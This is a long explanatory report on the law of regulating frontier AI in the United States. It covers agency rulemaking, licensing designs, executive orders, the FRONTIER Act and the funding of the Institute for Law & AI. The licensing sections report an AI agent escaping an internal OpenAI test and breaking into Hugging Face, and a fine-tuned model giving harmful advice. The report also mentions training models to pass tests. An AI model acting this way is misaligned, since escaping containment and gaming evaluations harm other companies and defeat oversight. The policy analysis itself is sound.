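# Legal research on regulating frontier AI in the United States: licensing, agency authority, constitutional limits and preemption

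## What does it take, legally, to regulate frontier AI in the United States?

Frontier AI regulation is the body of statutes, agency rules and official orders that govern how companies develop and release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, defined frontier models as general models so capable that they could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert design a biological weapon. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, who wrote the paper, acknowledged that this definition was too loose for a regulator to apply. Legislators have since looked for a measurable criterion, most often the amount of computation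 used in training.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general frontier AI statute. The existing rules come from state legislatures, presidents, and agencies applying older federal statutes whose drafters never considered the technology. For several years, a small group of lawyers, mainly at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), has studied how far those older statutes apply to frontier AI and what a new one could lawfully contain. To understand their answers, readers need some administrative law, which governs what government agencies may do.

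### How an agency gets power and uses it

The Commerce Department needs legal authority to order an AI company to do something. Agencies get their authority to regulate from statutes that Congress enacts, though presidents sometimes delegate one of their own powers to an agency, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *The Rulemaking Process* (2013). Congress delegates because agencies have technical staff who can fill in details that legislators cannot. It can leave an agency less room to make its own policy by writing a more precise statute, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026).

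Congress might pass a one-sentence statute allowing the Secretary of Commerce to require frontier developers to report serious security incidents. Developers would not yet know what to report or when. The department would normally settle those details through notice-and-comment rulemaking, the default procedure under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. It would publish a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and cite the statute it relies on. The proposal might require developers to report any theft of a model within 72 hours. Anyone could then comment, typically for at least 30 days. Officials would have to read and answer the comments, and could revise the proposal. They would then publish the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, and it would usually take effect no sooner than 30 days later. Once in effect, the 72-hour deadline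 would bind developers just as a statute would.

Garvey (2017), in *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review*, noted that agencies issue the vast majority of their rules this way. The waiting periods alone come to about two months, and rulemakings often take a year or more. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews significant rules before publication and checks the cost-benefit analysis of the economically important ones. President Trump has also imposed what the Congressional Research Service calls a "ten-for-one rule" on new regulations, which is a further obstacle to new AI rules under him.

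An agency may skip notice and comment for nonbinding guidance, for military and foreign affairs functions, and where the procedure would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest. The last two exceptions matter more for frontier AI than for most subjects, because officials so often cite national security to justify acting on it.

An agency can also act on one company at a time. It can issue an order if a statute allows it. On June 12, 2026, for example, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports. An agency can instead enforce existing law by investigating a company and taking it to court. If a developer advertised a safeguard that its model did not have, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could sue it for deceiving customers, and would not need to write a rule about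 AI first.

### What a court can check

A company harmed by a final agency action can usually sue. The APA carries a strong presumption in favour of judicial review, and the Congressional Research Service lists the grounds on which a court may strike down a rule. In the imaginary case, for example, a court could find the rule arbitrary if the department had ignored solid evidence that nobody can investigate a theft in 72 hours. If the department had never published a proposal, the rule would fail on procedural grounds. A developer might argue that a duty to publish its reports violated a constitutional right, such as freedom of speech. And if the department had added a clause forbidding the release of any model without its approval, it would have exceeded its statutory authority, because Congress allowed it only to demand reports.

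Almost anything federal agencies try to do about frontier AI can be challenged as exceeding their statutory authority, because they are relying on old statutes. These challenges have become easier to win since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which means judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

The Anthropic letter shows how this argument works in practice. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a Mondaq article by lawyers at Mayer Brown, reports that the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a regulation about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The lawyers found no precedent for using these to control remote access to a model by every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing in part that the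 department exceeded the authority Congress gave it. But Congress exempted functions under the 2018 Act from most of the APA, including its provisions on judicial review, so a challenger faces more legal obstacles than the developer in the imaginary case.

### Registration, disclosure, audit and licensing

Most proposals for frontier AI law combine a few basic duties, and they differ considerably in how much they require of a company.

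Registration requires a developer to tell the government that it exists and what it is doing. It might, for example, file a form with the Commerce Department giving its name and the size of its planned training run. Nobody has to approve the form, but it gives officials some visibility, which Anderljung and colleagues treated as a precondition for regulating anything else.

A disclosure rule requires a company to reveal information to the public or to an agency. A typical example is a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah. It would require AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report incidents, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Fiefia withdrew the bill earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back. Such a rule can let the company decide what its protocol contains, so a developer with a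 poor protocol may comply by publishing it.

Under an audit requirement, a developer that has promised to test whether each model can help with cyberattacks would have to let an independent firm inspect the test records. The hard part is deciding what the auditor should compare those records with. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. Fiefia raised the conflict of interest that arises when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

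Under a licensing regime, a company may not act until a government body approves, just as a drug maker may not sell a new medicine before the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring licences to release frontier models, and possibly to develop them. No American statute sets up such a regime for AI. But in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the government had created a "de facto" one in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The description fits the restrictions on Anthropic better than the request to OpenAI, since a company can lawfully refuse a request.

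Licensing also differs from a power to stop a model in an emergency. The main House bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under that power, the developer may go ahead until the Secretary acts, and the Secretary has to justify the interruption. Licensing would instead require the developer to make the case for going ahead and wait for approval.

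In the summer of 2026, ARI complained that no law in force and no current proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. A legislature could add that requirement to any of these arrangements, but it would first have to define "adequate" or direct an agency to define it.

### States and presidents

Congress can legislate only under powers the Constitution grants it. For AI, the obvious one is its broad power over interstate commerce. States need no such grant and can regulate companies to protect their residents unless the Constitution or a valid federal law prevents it. This is why California, New York and Illinois could pass frontier AI laws while Congress was still debating. Congress can displace state laws by passing its own, which lawyers call preemption. Fiefia, a state politician who opposes broad preemption, would keep deepfakes and children's safety for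 the states but leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to officials of the executive branch. Richards (2021) points out in *Executive Orders* that neither the Constitution's text nor any statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders; lawyers accept the practice as inherent in the office, and each order's legal effect depends on the authority behind it. The president can tell the Secretary of Commerce how to use powers the Secretary already has, but needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to command private companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

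The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. In 1952 President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize the country's steel mills to keep a strike from interrupting production during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck the order down, as the National Constitution Center recounts in *Defining the president's constitutional powers to issue executive orders*. Lawyers still use the test from Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, which holds that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress and weakest when he acts against its will.

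President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 mostly told agencies to study, test or write guidance. One part required private companies to report on very large training runs, and for that part Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute. A president can undo a predecessor's executive orders, and Trump revoked all of this one on his first day back in office. Trump's own order of June 2, 2026 set up a way for developers to cooperate voluntarily with the government on new models. When his administration wanted to compel Anthropic ten days later, it turned to export control statutes.

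The same limit applies to his December 2025 order against state AI laws, which gives instructions to his own officials. It directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband money. The federal government followed with a legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the FTC. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), none of these efforts is a statute.

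### Where Congress stands

Congress has legislated on matters related to frontier AI. On December 1, 2026, the House voted 249 to 176 to give final approval to a bill that speeds up permits for data centres and energy projects on federal land, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026). The bill may affect how quickly companies can build these projects, but it puts no safety duties on anyone who trains a model.

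The FRONTIER Act is the closest thing to a general statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft in June 2026. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described the draft as a plan to write existing federal programs into law and temporarily suspend state AI laws. The version they introduced in July would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). It would require incident reports and independent audits.

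The bill looks unlikely to pass in 2026. House Republicans hoped to pass it before the Democrats, who won the November elections, take over on January 3, 2027, according to the Russian daily Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). But the two sponsors no longer agree on the text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to preserve stricter state laws, that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and that she might go ahead without him. None of the three speakers at the December 1 panel predicted a comprehensive law within a year.

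### The main events in order

- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI. Trump revokes it on January 20, 2025.
- June 28, 2024: The Supreme Court decides *Loper Bright* and ends Chevron deference, the rule that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
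- September 29, 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a statute on frontier developers. New York's governor signs the RAISE Act in December, and by the summer of 2026 Illinois has passed a law too.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
- June 4, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release their draft bill, with what Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes as a three-year preemption of state laws.
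- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department requires Anthropic to obtain a licence before it gives foreign nationals access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic switches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. On June 26 the department exempts some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5.
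- July 23, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress.
- November 19, 2026: Trahan publishes an outline of her revised bill, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand.

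## Who funds and produces this legal research?

LawAI, which has produced much of the research on these questions, grew out of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. Effective altruists try to work out how people can do the most good with limited money and time. In the autumn of 2018, the group had the idea of applying this approach to legal scholarship by asking which problems lawyers should study to make their research matter most.

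Four researchers founded the Legal Priorities Project. Christoph Winter, who taught law in Mexico City and was also affiliated with Harvard, led it. The others were Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, Eric Martínez of MIT and Jonas Schuett of Goethe University Frankfurt. When the project introduced itself in August 2020, it had already raised two rounds of funding from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

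The project's founders drew on longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a key moral priority. They began with advanced AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions. In the project's January 2021 research agenda, Winter, Schuett and colleagues also listed space governance and animal law as areas to explore later.

As late as 2022, much of the project's output concerned future generations. Martínez and Winter surveyed legal academics around the world about legal protection for people not yet born. Colleagues analysed a British bill and a United Nations declaration on the same theme. One effort that did bear on American regulation was an essay contest on how US agencies should count catastrophic risks when they weigh costs and benefits. The Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave the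 contest $137,500, according to *ftx grants*, a list of the fund's awards. The fund hoped the essays would contribute to a revision of the White House's guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

### The turn to AI and American law

In its 2022 annual report, published in May 2023, the Legal Priorities Project explained why it would now concentrate on AI. Its staff now expected very powerful AI much sooner than before. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made policymakers and legal academics take the subject seriously, and researchers increasingly agreed on some useful measures, such as safety testing and controls on computing power. The staff also thought they had already made much of the case for protecting future generations, so further work on it would add less.

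After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the project also found academics and policymakers less receptive to openly longtermist work.

The project's staff moved towards American law because they thought powerful AI might come soon, and that if it did, a US company would probably build it. The project listed questions of US law to study, including First Amendment rights and the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. Lawyers are still arguing about both in 2026. The project also planned to write more reports for officials and fewer academic articles, and wanted to hire a senior researcher who knew US law.

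It later dropped its other subjects and took the name LawAI, though its tax filings still use the name Legal Priorities Inc. LawAI's current account of this history, in *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, is simpler and does not mention effective altruism or FTX. In that account, the founders met at Harvard in 2019, explored subjects from pandemics to institutional design, and concluded that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time.

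### What LawAI does now

LawAI grew from 20 to 28 staff during 2025 and spent $5.1 million, about 71% of it on staff, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its main offices are in Washington and in Cambridge, England.

The US team studies what powers regulators already have, how a law could use computing power as a trigger, and how liability and insurance law would apply to AI companies. It also works directly for state and federal legislatures, drafting model bills, reviewing other people's drafts and briefing staff on particular legal questions. In April 2025 it sent comments on definitions, liability and whistleblower protection to the expert group advising California on frontier models. In June, while the Senate was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, the team briefed congressional staff and circulated memos on the proposal. It took questions on subjects ranging from broadband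 funding to the Senate's rules for budget bills.

Winter advised the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act, on the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. LawAI's EU team is also writing a legal commentary on the Act with the University of Cambridge.

A third team, Legal Frontiers, works on ideas that no legislature has yet taken up. Its main idea is "law-following AI", the proposal that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions, as a law-abiding employee would.

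LawAI also trains lawyers through seasonal research fellowships, which drew 6,089 applications in 2025, up from 638 the year before. Fellows work on a research project with LawAI staff, and some later work in government. In 2025, two former LawAI research scholars joined the European AI Office, which Winter was advising. Several American law professors, including Alan Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Gabriel Weil, hold visiting or part-time posts at LawAI, so its research is not always clearly separate from independent academic work.

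### Where LawAI's money comes from

The organization's income was modest until 2024, when it rose about eightfold. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc*, which compiles the annual tax returns that American charities file.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $156,499 | $50,388 |
| 2021 | $750,428 | $439,049 |
| 2022 | $1,458,617 | $1,144,643 |
| 2023 | $963,314 | $1,116,668 |
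| 2024 | $7,852,814 | $2,055,293 |

Most of the early donors belonged to the effective altruism movement or had ties to it. By July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*, the project had received over $260,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over $130,000 from Effective Altruism Funds and nearly $1.2 million from the FTX Future Fund. Total revenue from 2020 to 2022 was about $2.4 million. If FTX paid its grants in full, it supplied about half of that.

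Open Philanthropy came later and gave less. This is the grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna do most of their giving. It has made three known grants to the organization:

- Open Philanthropy gave $170,000 for general support, apparently in June 2023.
- It gave another $75,000 for the Open Philanthropy summer fellowship grant in law and AI, which Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project* dates to August 2023.
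- A third grant, of $34,000, paid for research on litigation in South Asia. Open Philanthropy hoped that such lawsuits could advance animal rights, pandemic prevention and AI safety, so the money had little to do with American regulation.

Together the three come to $279,000, or about 2.5% of the organization's revenue from 2020 to 2024.

The organization ran a deficit in 2023 and ended the year with net assets of $225,945, enough for roughly ten weeks of spending, so it needed new money. A year later it had $6 million, enough to cover all its spending in 2025.

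The largest known contribution behind this change was $4,974,689 from National Philanthropic Trust, according to Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, which draws on grantmakers' tax filings. That is about 65% of the contributions LawAI reported for 2024. Grantable also lists $245,000 from Vanguard Charitable, $75,000 from Good Ventures, which is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and $15,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The sources of about $2.4 million of the year's contributions remain unidentified, though the totals may not match exactly because grantmakers use different fiscal years.

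National Philanthropic Trust probably gave to LawAI on donors' advice, because it mainly runs donor-advised funds. A donor can give money to the trust, take the tax deduction at once, and recommend a charity months or years later. The trust almost always follows the recommendation, but it legally owns the money, so it is the grantmaker. It has to disclose that it paid LawAI, but not who advised it to. LawAI doesn't have to name its donors publicly either. Vanguard Charitable works the same way.

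Grantable lists an earlier payment of $34,000 from National Philanthropic Trust to the organization in 2023, the same amount as Open Philanthropy's litigation grant. If these are the same money, Open Philanthropy has paid this organization through the trust at least once and might also have supplied the $5 million. But a match between two small sums is weak evidence, and the trust handles money for thousands of donors.

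LawAI thanks "foundations and individual donors" in its annual report for 2025 without naming any. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommends LawAI to them in *Institute for Law and AI (LawAI)*, arguing that legislators need expert help to write AI laws that can survive a legal challenge.

### Who else does this work

Open Philanthropy funded legal research on AI before the Legal Priorities Project existed. In May 2017 it gave the UCLA School of Law $1,536,222, more than five times its known grants to LawAI. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law* describes a plan by professors Edward Parson and Richard Re to hire two fellows for three years to write papers and hold workshops on AI governance.

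Open Philanthropy's *University of Minnesota* records another grant, of $74,132 in June 2024, for a project led by Dongyeop Kang. He was developing tests of how well language models can do legal tasks, which is a different subject from how the law should treat the models. A larger and more relevant grant, of $2,725,000 in June 2025, went to the Governance of AI Lab at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). Noam Kolt, who teaches law and computer science there, is also a LawAI research affiliate.

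Open Philanthropy also funds several think tanks that publish comparable analysis. In February 2025 it gave two grants totalling $2,995,207 to GovAI, a British research centre where *Frontier AI Regulation*'s lead author works. It gave $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and more than $15 million in 2023 to RAND, though RAND earns most of its income from government contracts.

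People also move between these groups. Schuett went from the Legal Priorities Project to GovAI. Helen Toner investigated the UCLA grant for Open Philanthropy and was CSET's interim director when she spoke to LawAI's fellows in 2025.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Lawfare, a nonprofit publication on law and national security, have broader funding, but not everything they publish is independent of LawAI. Charlie Bullock, a LawAI researcher, published his proposal for federal preemption in Lawfare, and Rozenshtein has published there while holding a LawAI fellowship. Counting authors is therefore a better way to measure how many experts agree on a legal point than counting publications.

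Other producers do not need philanthropic funding. The Congressional Research Service is publicly funded and works for Congress. Law firms such as Mayer Brown and Crowell & Moring publish analysis to inform and attract clients. These firms have their own interests because new AI rules would bind some of their clients. Law schools also do this work outside the effective altruism network. UC Law SF (2024), a public law school in San Francisco, launched an institute on AI, law and innovation under Professor Feldman, who has given Congress technical advice on regulating AI.

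### Do the funders shape the agenda?

In October 2023 the journalist Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows who worked in congressional offices. Critics of this network thought it pushed lawmakers to focus on speculative catastrophes at the expense of harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and that this helped the large AI companies. The same concern applies to legal research. A funder can influence which questions get studied without telling lawyers what to conclude. If it pays ten lawyers to study catastrophic risk and none to study biased hiring software, legislators will find detailed answers only about catastrophic risk.

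The Legal Priorities Project itself provides some of the best evidence for this concern. In its report for 2022, it acknowledged it had relied mainly on large effective altruist grantmakers and said it wanted to avoid depending on one or a few donors. It offered major donors a private version of the report with confidential updates. It also said its main difficulty was finding senior legal researchers who already knew about longtermism or existential risk. Hiring on that basis tends to preserve an organization's outlook, regardless of who funds it.

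Two of the project's five directors in 2022, O'Keefe and Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI. Both left the board in September 2023, and O'Keefe later became LawAI's director of research.

LawAI responds that it takes its independence seriously, has no party affiliation and works with people across political lines. The Legal Priorities Project had also defended its narrow funding on practical grounds, arguing that an organization working on neglected subjects will, almost by definition, find few funders.

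The order of events is a better defence against the charge that Open Philanthropy set LawAI's agenda. The founders were working on AI and other existential risks by 2020, and the project announced its turn towards AI in May 2023, before the first Open Philanthropy grant with a known date. Funders seem more likely to have chosen researchers who already agreed with them. This makes it less likely that LawAI's lawyers change their conclusions to please a donor, and other lawyers can check those conclusions against the statutes and cases. The timing does little to answer the complaint about which questions get studied, because the early donors largely shared the founders' priorities.

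LawAI's current dependence on any one funder is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy's known grants are a small part of LawAI's income, while money from National Philanthropic Trust is nearly half of what LawAI received from 2020 to 2024. LawAI could settle much of the argument by naming the donor or donors behind that money, though the law does not require it to.

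## How would a licence for frontier AI work?

The government could require a licence when a developer acquires the thousands of specialised chips needed to train a frontier model, when it trains the model, or when it releases the model to customers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* uses "AI Oversight" to mean a regime in which the government would track and license the hardware for making frontier systems, track and license their creation, and license their dissemination. The institute concluded that such a regime would almost certainly need a new statute, because existing powers could supply only parts of it.

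### Which activities would need approval

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, the RAND analyst Gregory Smith (2024) used Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would apply for a licence to train a model there, and apply again to offer the finished model to customers.

Smith also described simpler versions. A developer could get one licence before starting work and keep it by meeting conditions throughout. Or the law could require a licence only for release, and the agency could refuse it if the developer had trained the model carelessly.

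Licensing only the release would interrupt research least, but a model can do harm before anyone applies to release it. Smith worried that a rival country could steal a model from a poorly secured data centre. Anderljung and colleagues added that developers use models internally and test them on small groups well before a wide release, and that a company might never release some models.

An incident in July 2026 supports this argument. An autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside an internal OpenAI test and involved a model the company had not released. A release licence would not have applied, but a licence to train might have if its conditions had covered how the company isolated its models during testing.

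### What the applicant would have to show

Anderljung and colleagues' proposal has three parts. The first is a process in which AI researchers, safety experts and consumer representatives develop and keep revising safety standards. The second is registration and reporting, and the third is a way to make companies comply. Licensing is only one option for the third part. Companies could instead volunteer for certification, or a regulator could fine them after they broke a standard. Licensing would not work without standards and reporting, because officials need standards to judge applications against and information to notice when a company is training a model without a licence.

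To train a model, a developer would mainly have to show that it could keep the model secure. The developer would also keep a register of risks and incidents, and assess risks before each new training run. Smith would add programmes against insider threats and hardware protections for the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. To release the model, the developer would present test results, which might show whether the model helps users make biological weapons and what the developer had done about any dangers testers found.

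Congress would also have to decide what a developer must show to get a licence. Anderljung and colleagues would grant a release licence to a developer that complied with the safety standards. Smith would also require the developer to demonstrate that the model itself behaves safely. An inspector can check whether a company ran its tests and secured its servers. But Smith acknowledged that the science of evaluating models was in its infancy, and that even leading developers discover problems after release. If a statute required proof of safety, the agency might have to refuse nearly every application or accept weak evidence.

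### Conditions, renewal and suspension

Developers would still have duties after approval. Smith suggested that they monitor what users ask and how the model answers, to find and report dangers the tests missed. Anderljung and colleagues proposed repeating the risk assessment when someone discovers a significant new capability, or when a new technique makes an already released model more powerful.

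The Administrative Procedure Act sets default rules for federal licences. If a company applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity, the old licence stays in force until the agency decides. Before it begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, the agency must normally give the company written notice and a chance to correct the problem. It can skip this step if the violation was wilful or public safety requires it. Officials who regulate frontier AI would probably cite public safety often, so a developer might have to take its model off the market before it could contest the decision.

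The developer could sue. But a court that finds a mistake usually sends the decision back to the agency, and the model would stay off the market in the meantime unless a judge paused the suspension.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested penalising violations by publicising them, fining companies and revoking licences. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, indicates how large the fines could be, although it would not create a licence. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers operators that earned at least $500 million from a system in the previous year, an amount the maximum fine would reach in 25 days.

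### Comparisons with other licensed industries

Supporters of licensing point out that the government already requires permission for many dangerous activities. As a research fellow, Alex Mark examined the legal risks of licensing models in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which his supervisors described as a starting point. A version called *Governing AI R&D* (2025) names aircraft certification, staged drug approval and nuclear licensing as templates. Each shows how part of an AI licence could work, but none fits AI completely.

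The most familiar comparison is drug approval, which relies on clinical trials of a drug for particular uses. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains why this method does not carry over to AI. Drug makers can draw on established science about which risks to look for and how to run the trials, whereas AI developers rely on red-teaming, in which testers use largely ad hoc methods to try to make a model do something harmful. A general-purpose model also has no fixed list of uses to test.

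An approved drug keeps the same active ingredient, whereas developers often retrain a model after release. Even a narrow change can have wide effects. Hadfield cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on insecure computer code. The model then wrote insecure code, but it also advised users with marital problems to hire a hitman. A licensing statute would have to say which changes need fresh approval. Requiring approval for every update would delay even urgent security fixes, but if few updates needed it, a company could gradually replace the model that the agency had approved.

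The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, which are complex machines that contain a lot of software. It approves an aircraft's design, and the manufacturer needs further approval for significant changes. Programmers write the rules in an autopilot, so engineers can predict how it will behave and trace a failure to its source, but they cannot yet do this with a frontier model.

Anderljung and colleagues found a closer match in experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may fly them, even for research. That is a precedent for licensing AI development. The authorities can keep a test flight away from crowded areas, but the Hugging Face breach showed that an AI agent can get out of a test and attack another company's computers.

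Nuclear regulators have traditionally licensed a power plant before construction and again before operation, and an AI agency might similarly license training and then release. But revoking a licence would have little effect once a model's weights had been published. A reactor stays in one place, and inspectors can visit it or order the operator to shut it down. By contrast, when Meta published the weights of its Llama models, anyone could download and alter them, and no regulator could have recalled the copies.

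The Federal Select Agent Program, which covers people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins, is a better comparison for the danger of theft. They must register, follow handling rules, undergo security checks and admit inspectors. But the government can list the germs and toxins by name, while a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it.

Regulators could handle constant updates as they do in banking, where they license the bank and then supervise it. Anderljung and colleagues noted that an AI licence could likewise cover either a company or a particular activity. A licensed company could update its models without applying each time. But the agency would lose the chance to check each model before release, and many supporters see that check as the main reason to have a licence.

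### Detailed rules or broad principles

The standard for granting a licence could be a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", or a rule, such as a requirement that developers test for dangerous capabilities by a set procedure. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. Companies can tell more easily whether they have followed a rule, and rules are cheaper for regulators to enforce. But rules go out of date, and companies may follow them mechanically without making anything safer. A principle adapts better to new technology, though companies have to guess what it requires.

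According to Hadfield, a 2024 Chinese draft standard for licensing AI models required a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard list "correctly". Officials can easily apply a rule this specific, but a developer could train its model to pass the test without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mainly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. More detailed rules would follow as people learned which safety practices work. They said they were assuming, among other things, that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

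That last assumption is harder to defend for a licence than for other kinds of regulation. If a company misreads a vague principle, an ordinary regulator might fine it, but the company can often keep selling its product during the dispute. A licensing agency can keep the product off the market until the dispute is resolved. Vague standards also make it easier for officials to refuse a licence for political reasons. Schuett and colleagues make a good case for principles in general, but a licensing statute would need more precise grounds for refusal.

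### Registration as a lighter first step

Hadfield, who co-wrote Anderljung's paper, argues that governments know too little about frontier models to regulate them well and should begin by registering them. She first proposed this in July 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would tell a national registry how much computing power and data they had used, where the data came from, what tests they had run and what they knew about the model's abilities and risks. Developers would not have to run any particular test or meet any safety standard. The government would keep the information confidential and use it to build its own expertise.

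Customers would do much of the enforcement. A business buying access to a model would have to check that the model was registered, just as an employer must check that a new employee may work in the country. Businesses that failed to check would face a penalty. Foreign developers would have to register if they wanted American business customers. If the government learned of a serious danger, it could use what Hadfield calls an "off-switch" and suspend a model's registration, which would quickly cut off its market.

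Because registration would let officials suspend a model, they would need grounds for doing so, and Congress would have to settle many of the same questions as it would for a licence. Customers would need software to confirm a model's registration status, perhaps every time one of their programs used it. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model and runs it internally should have to check.

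Registration would still be much easier to introduce than a licence, because nobody would have to agree on a safety test first. If Congress later wanted licensing, officials would already know who the developers were and what tests they were running.

### Objections and replies

Any licensing agency would struggle to find enough people who understand frontier models, since most of these experts work in industry or universities. If officials rely on developers to explain the technology, they may come to serve the developers' interests, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Anderljung and colleagues suggested consulting independent experts, rotating officials between jobs and making them wait before moving between the agency and the companies it regulates. But waiting periods would make it harder to recruit engineers from AI companies, because they could not easily go back.

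Licensing could also protect the largest companies from competition, because they can most easily afford the lawyers and tests needed for an application. Some of Anderljung's co-authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which gives critics a reason for suspicion, though the paper states that it does not represent their employers' views. Anderljung and his co-authors replied that licensing should cover only the riskiest activities and that the government could subsidise compliance for smaller developers. Limiting the scope would protect most start-ups and university laboratories, but it would not help a new company about to train its first frontier model, which is the kind of competitor the large companies have most reason to fear.

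Another objection is that officials might abuse the power. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that a government able to shut down models could punish companies it dislikes or censor their models' output. It proposes setting a clear, largely objective threshold for catastrophic risk and requiring officials to make their case before a judge. Cato was writing about shutdown powers, but the argument applies at least as strongly to licensing, since an agency could hurt a company just by processing its application slowly.

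The main argument for licensing is that some harms would be too severe to deal with afterwards. Fines and lawsuits cannot undo a biological weapon attack, and the developer might be unable to pay for the damage. Anderljung and colleagues still thought licensing was justified only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They warned in 2023 that licensing could be excessive for the models of the time.

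The Hugging Face breach adds to the evidence of danger, but it is weaker evidence that milder regulation would fail, because Congress had not yet required even registration or incident reports. Until there are better tests of model safety, the case for licensing developers based on their security and internal practices is stronger than the case for making officials certify that a model is safe.

### What happened to licensing in Congress

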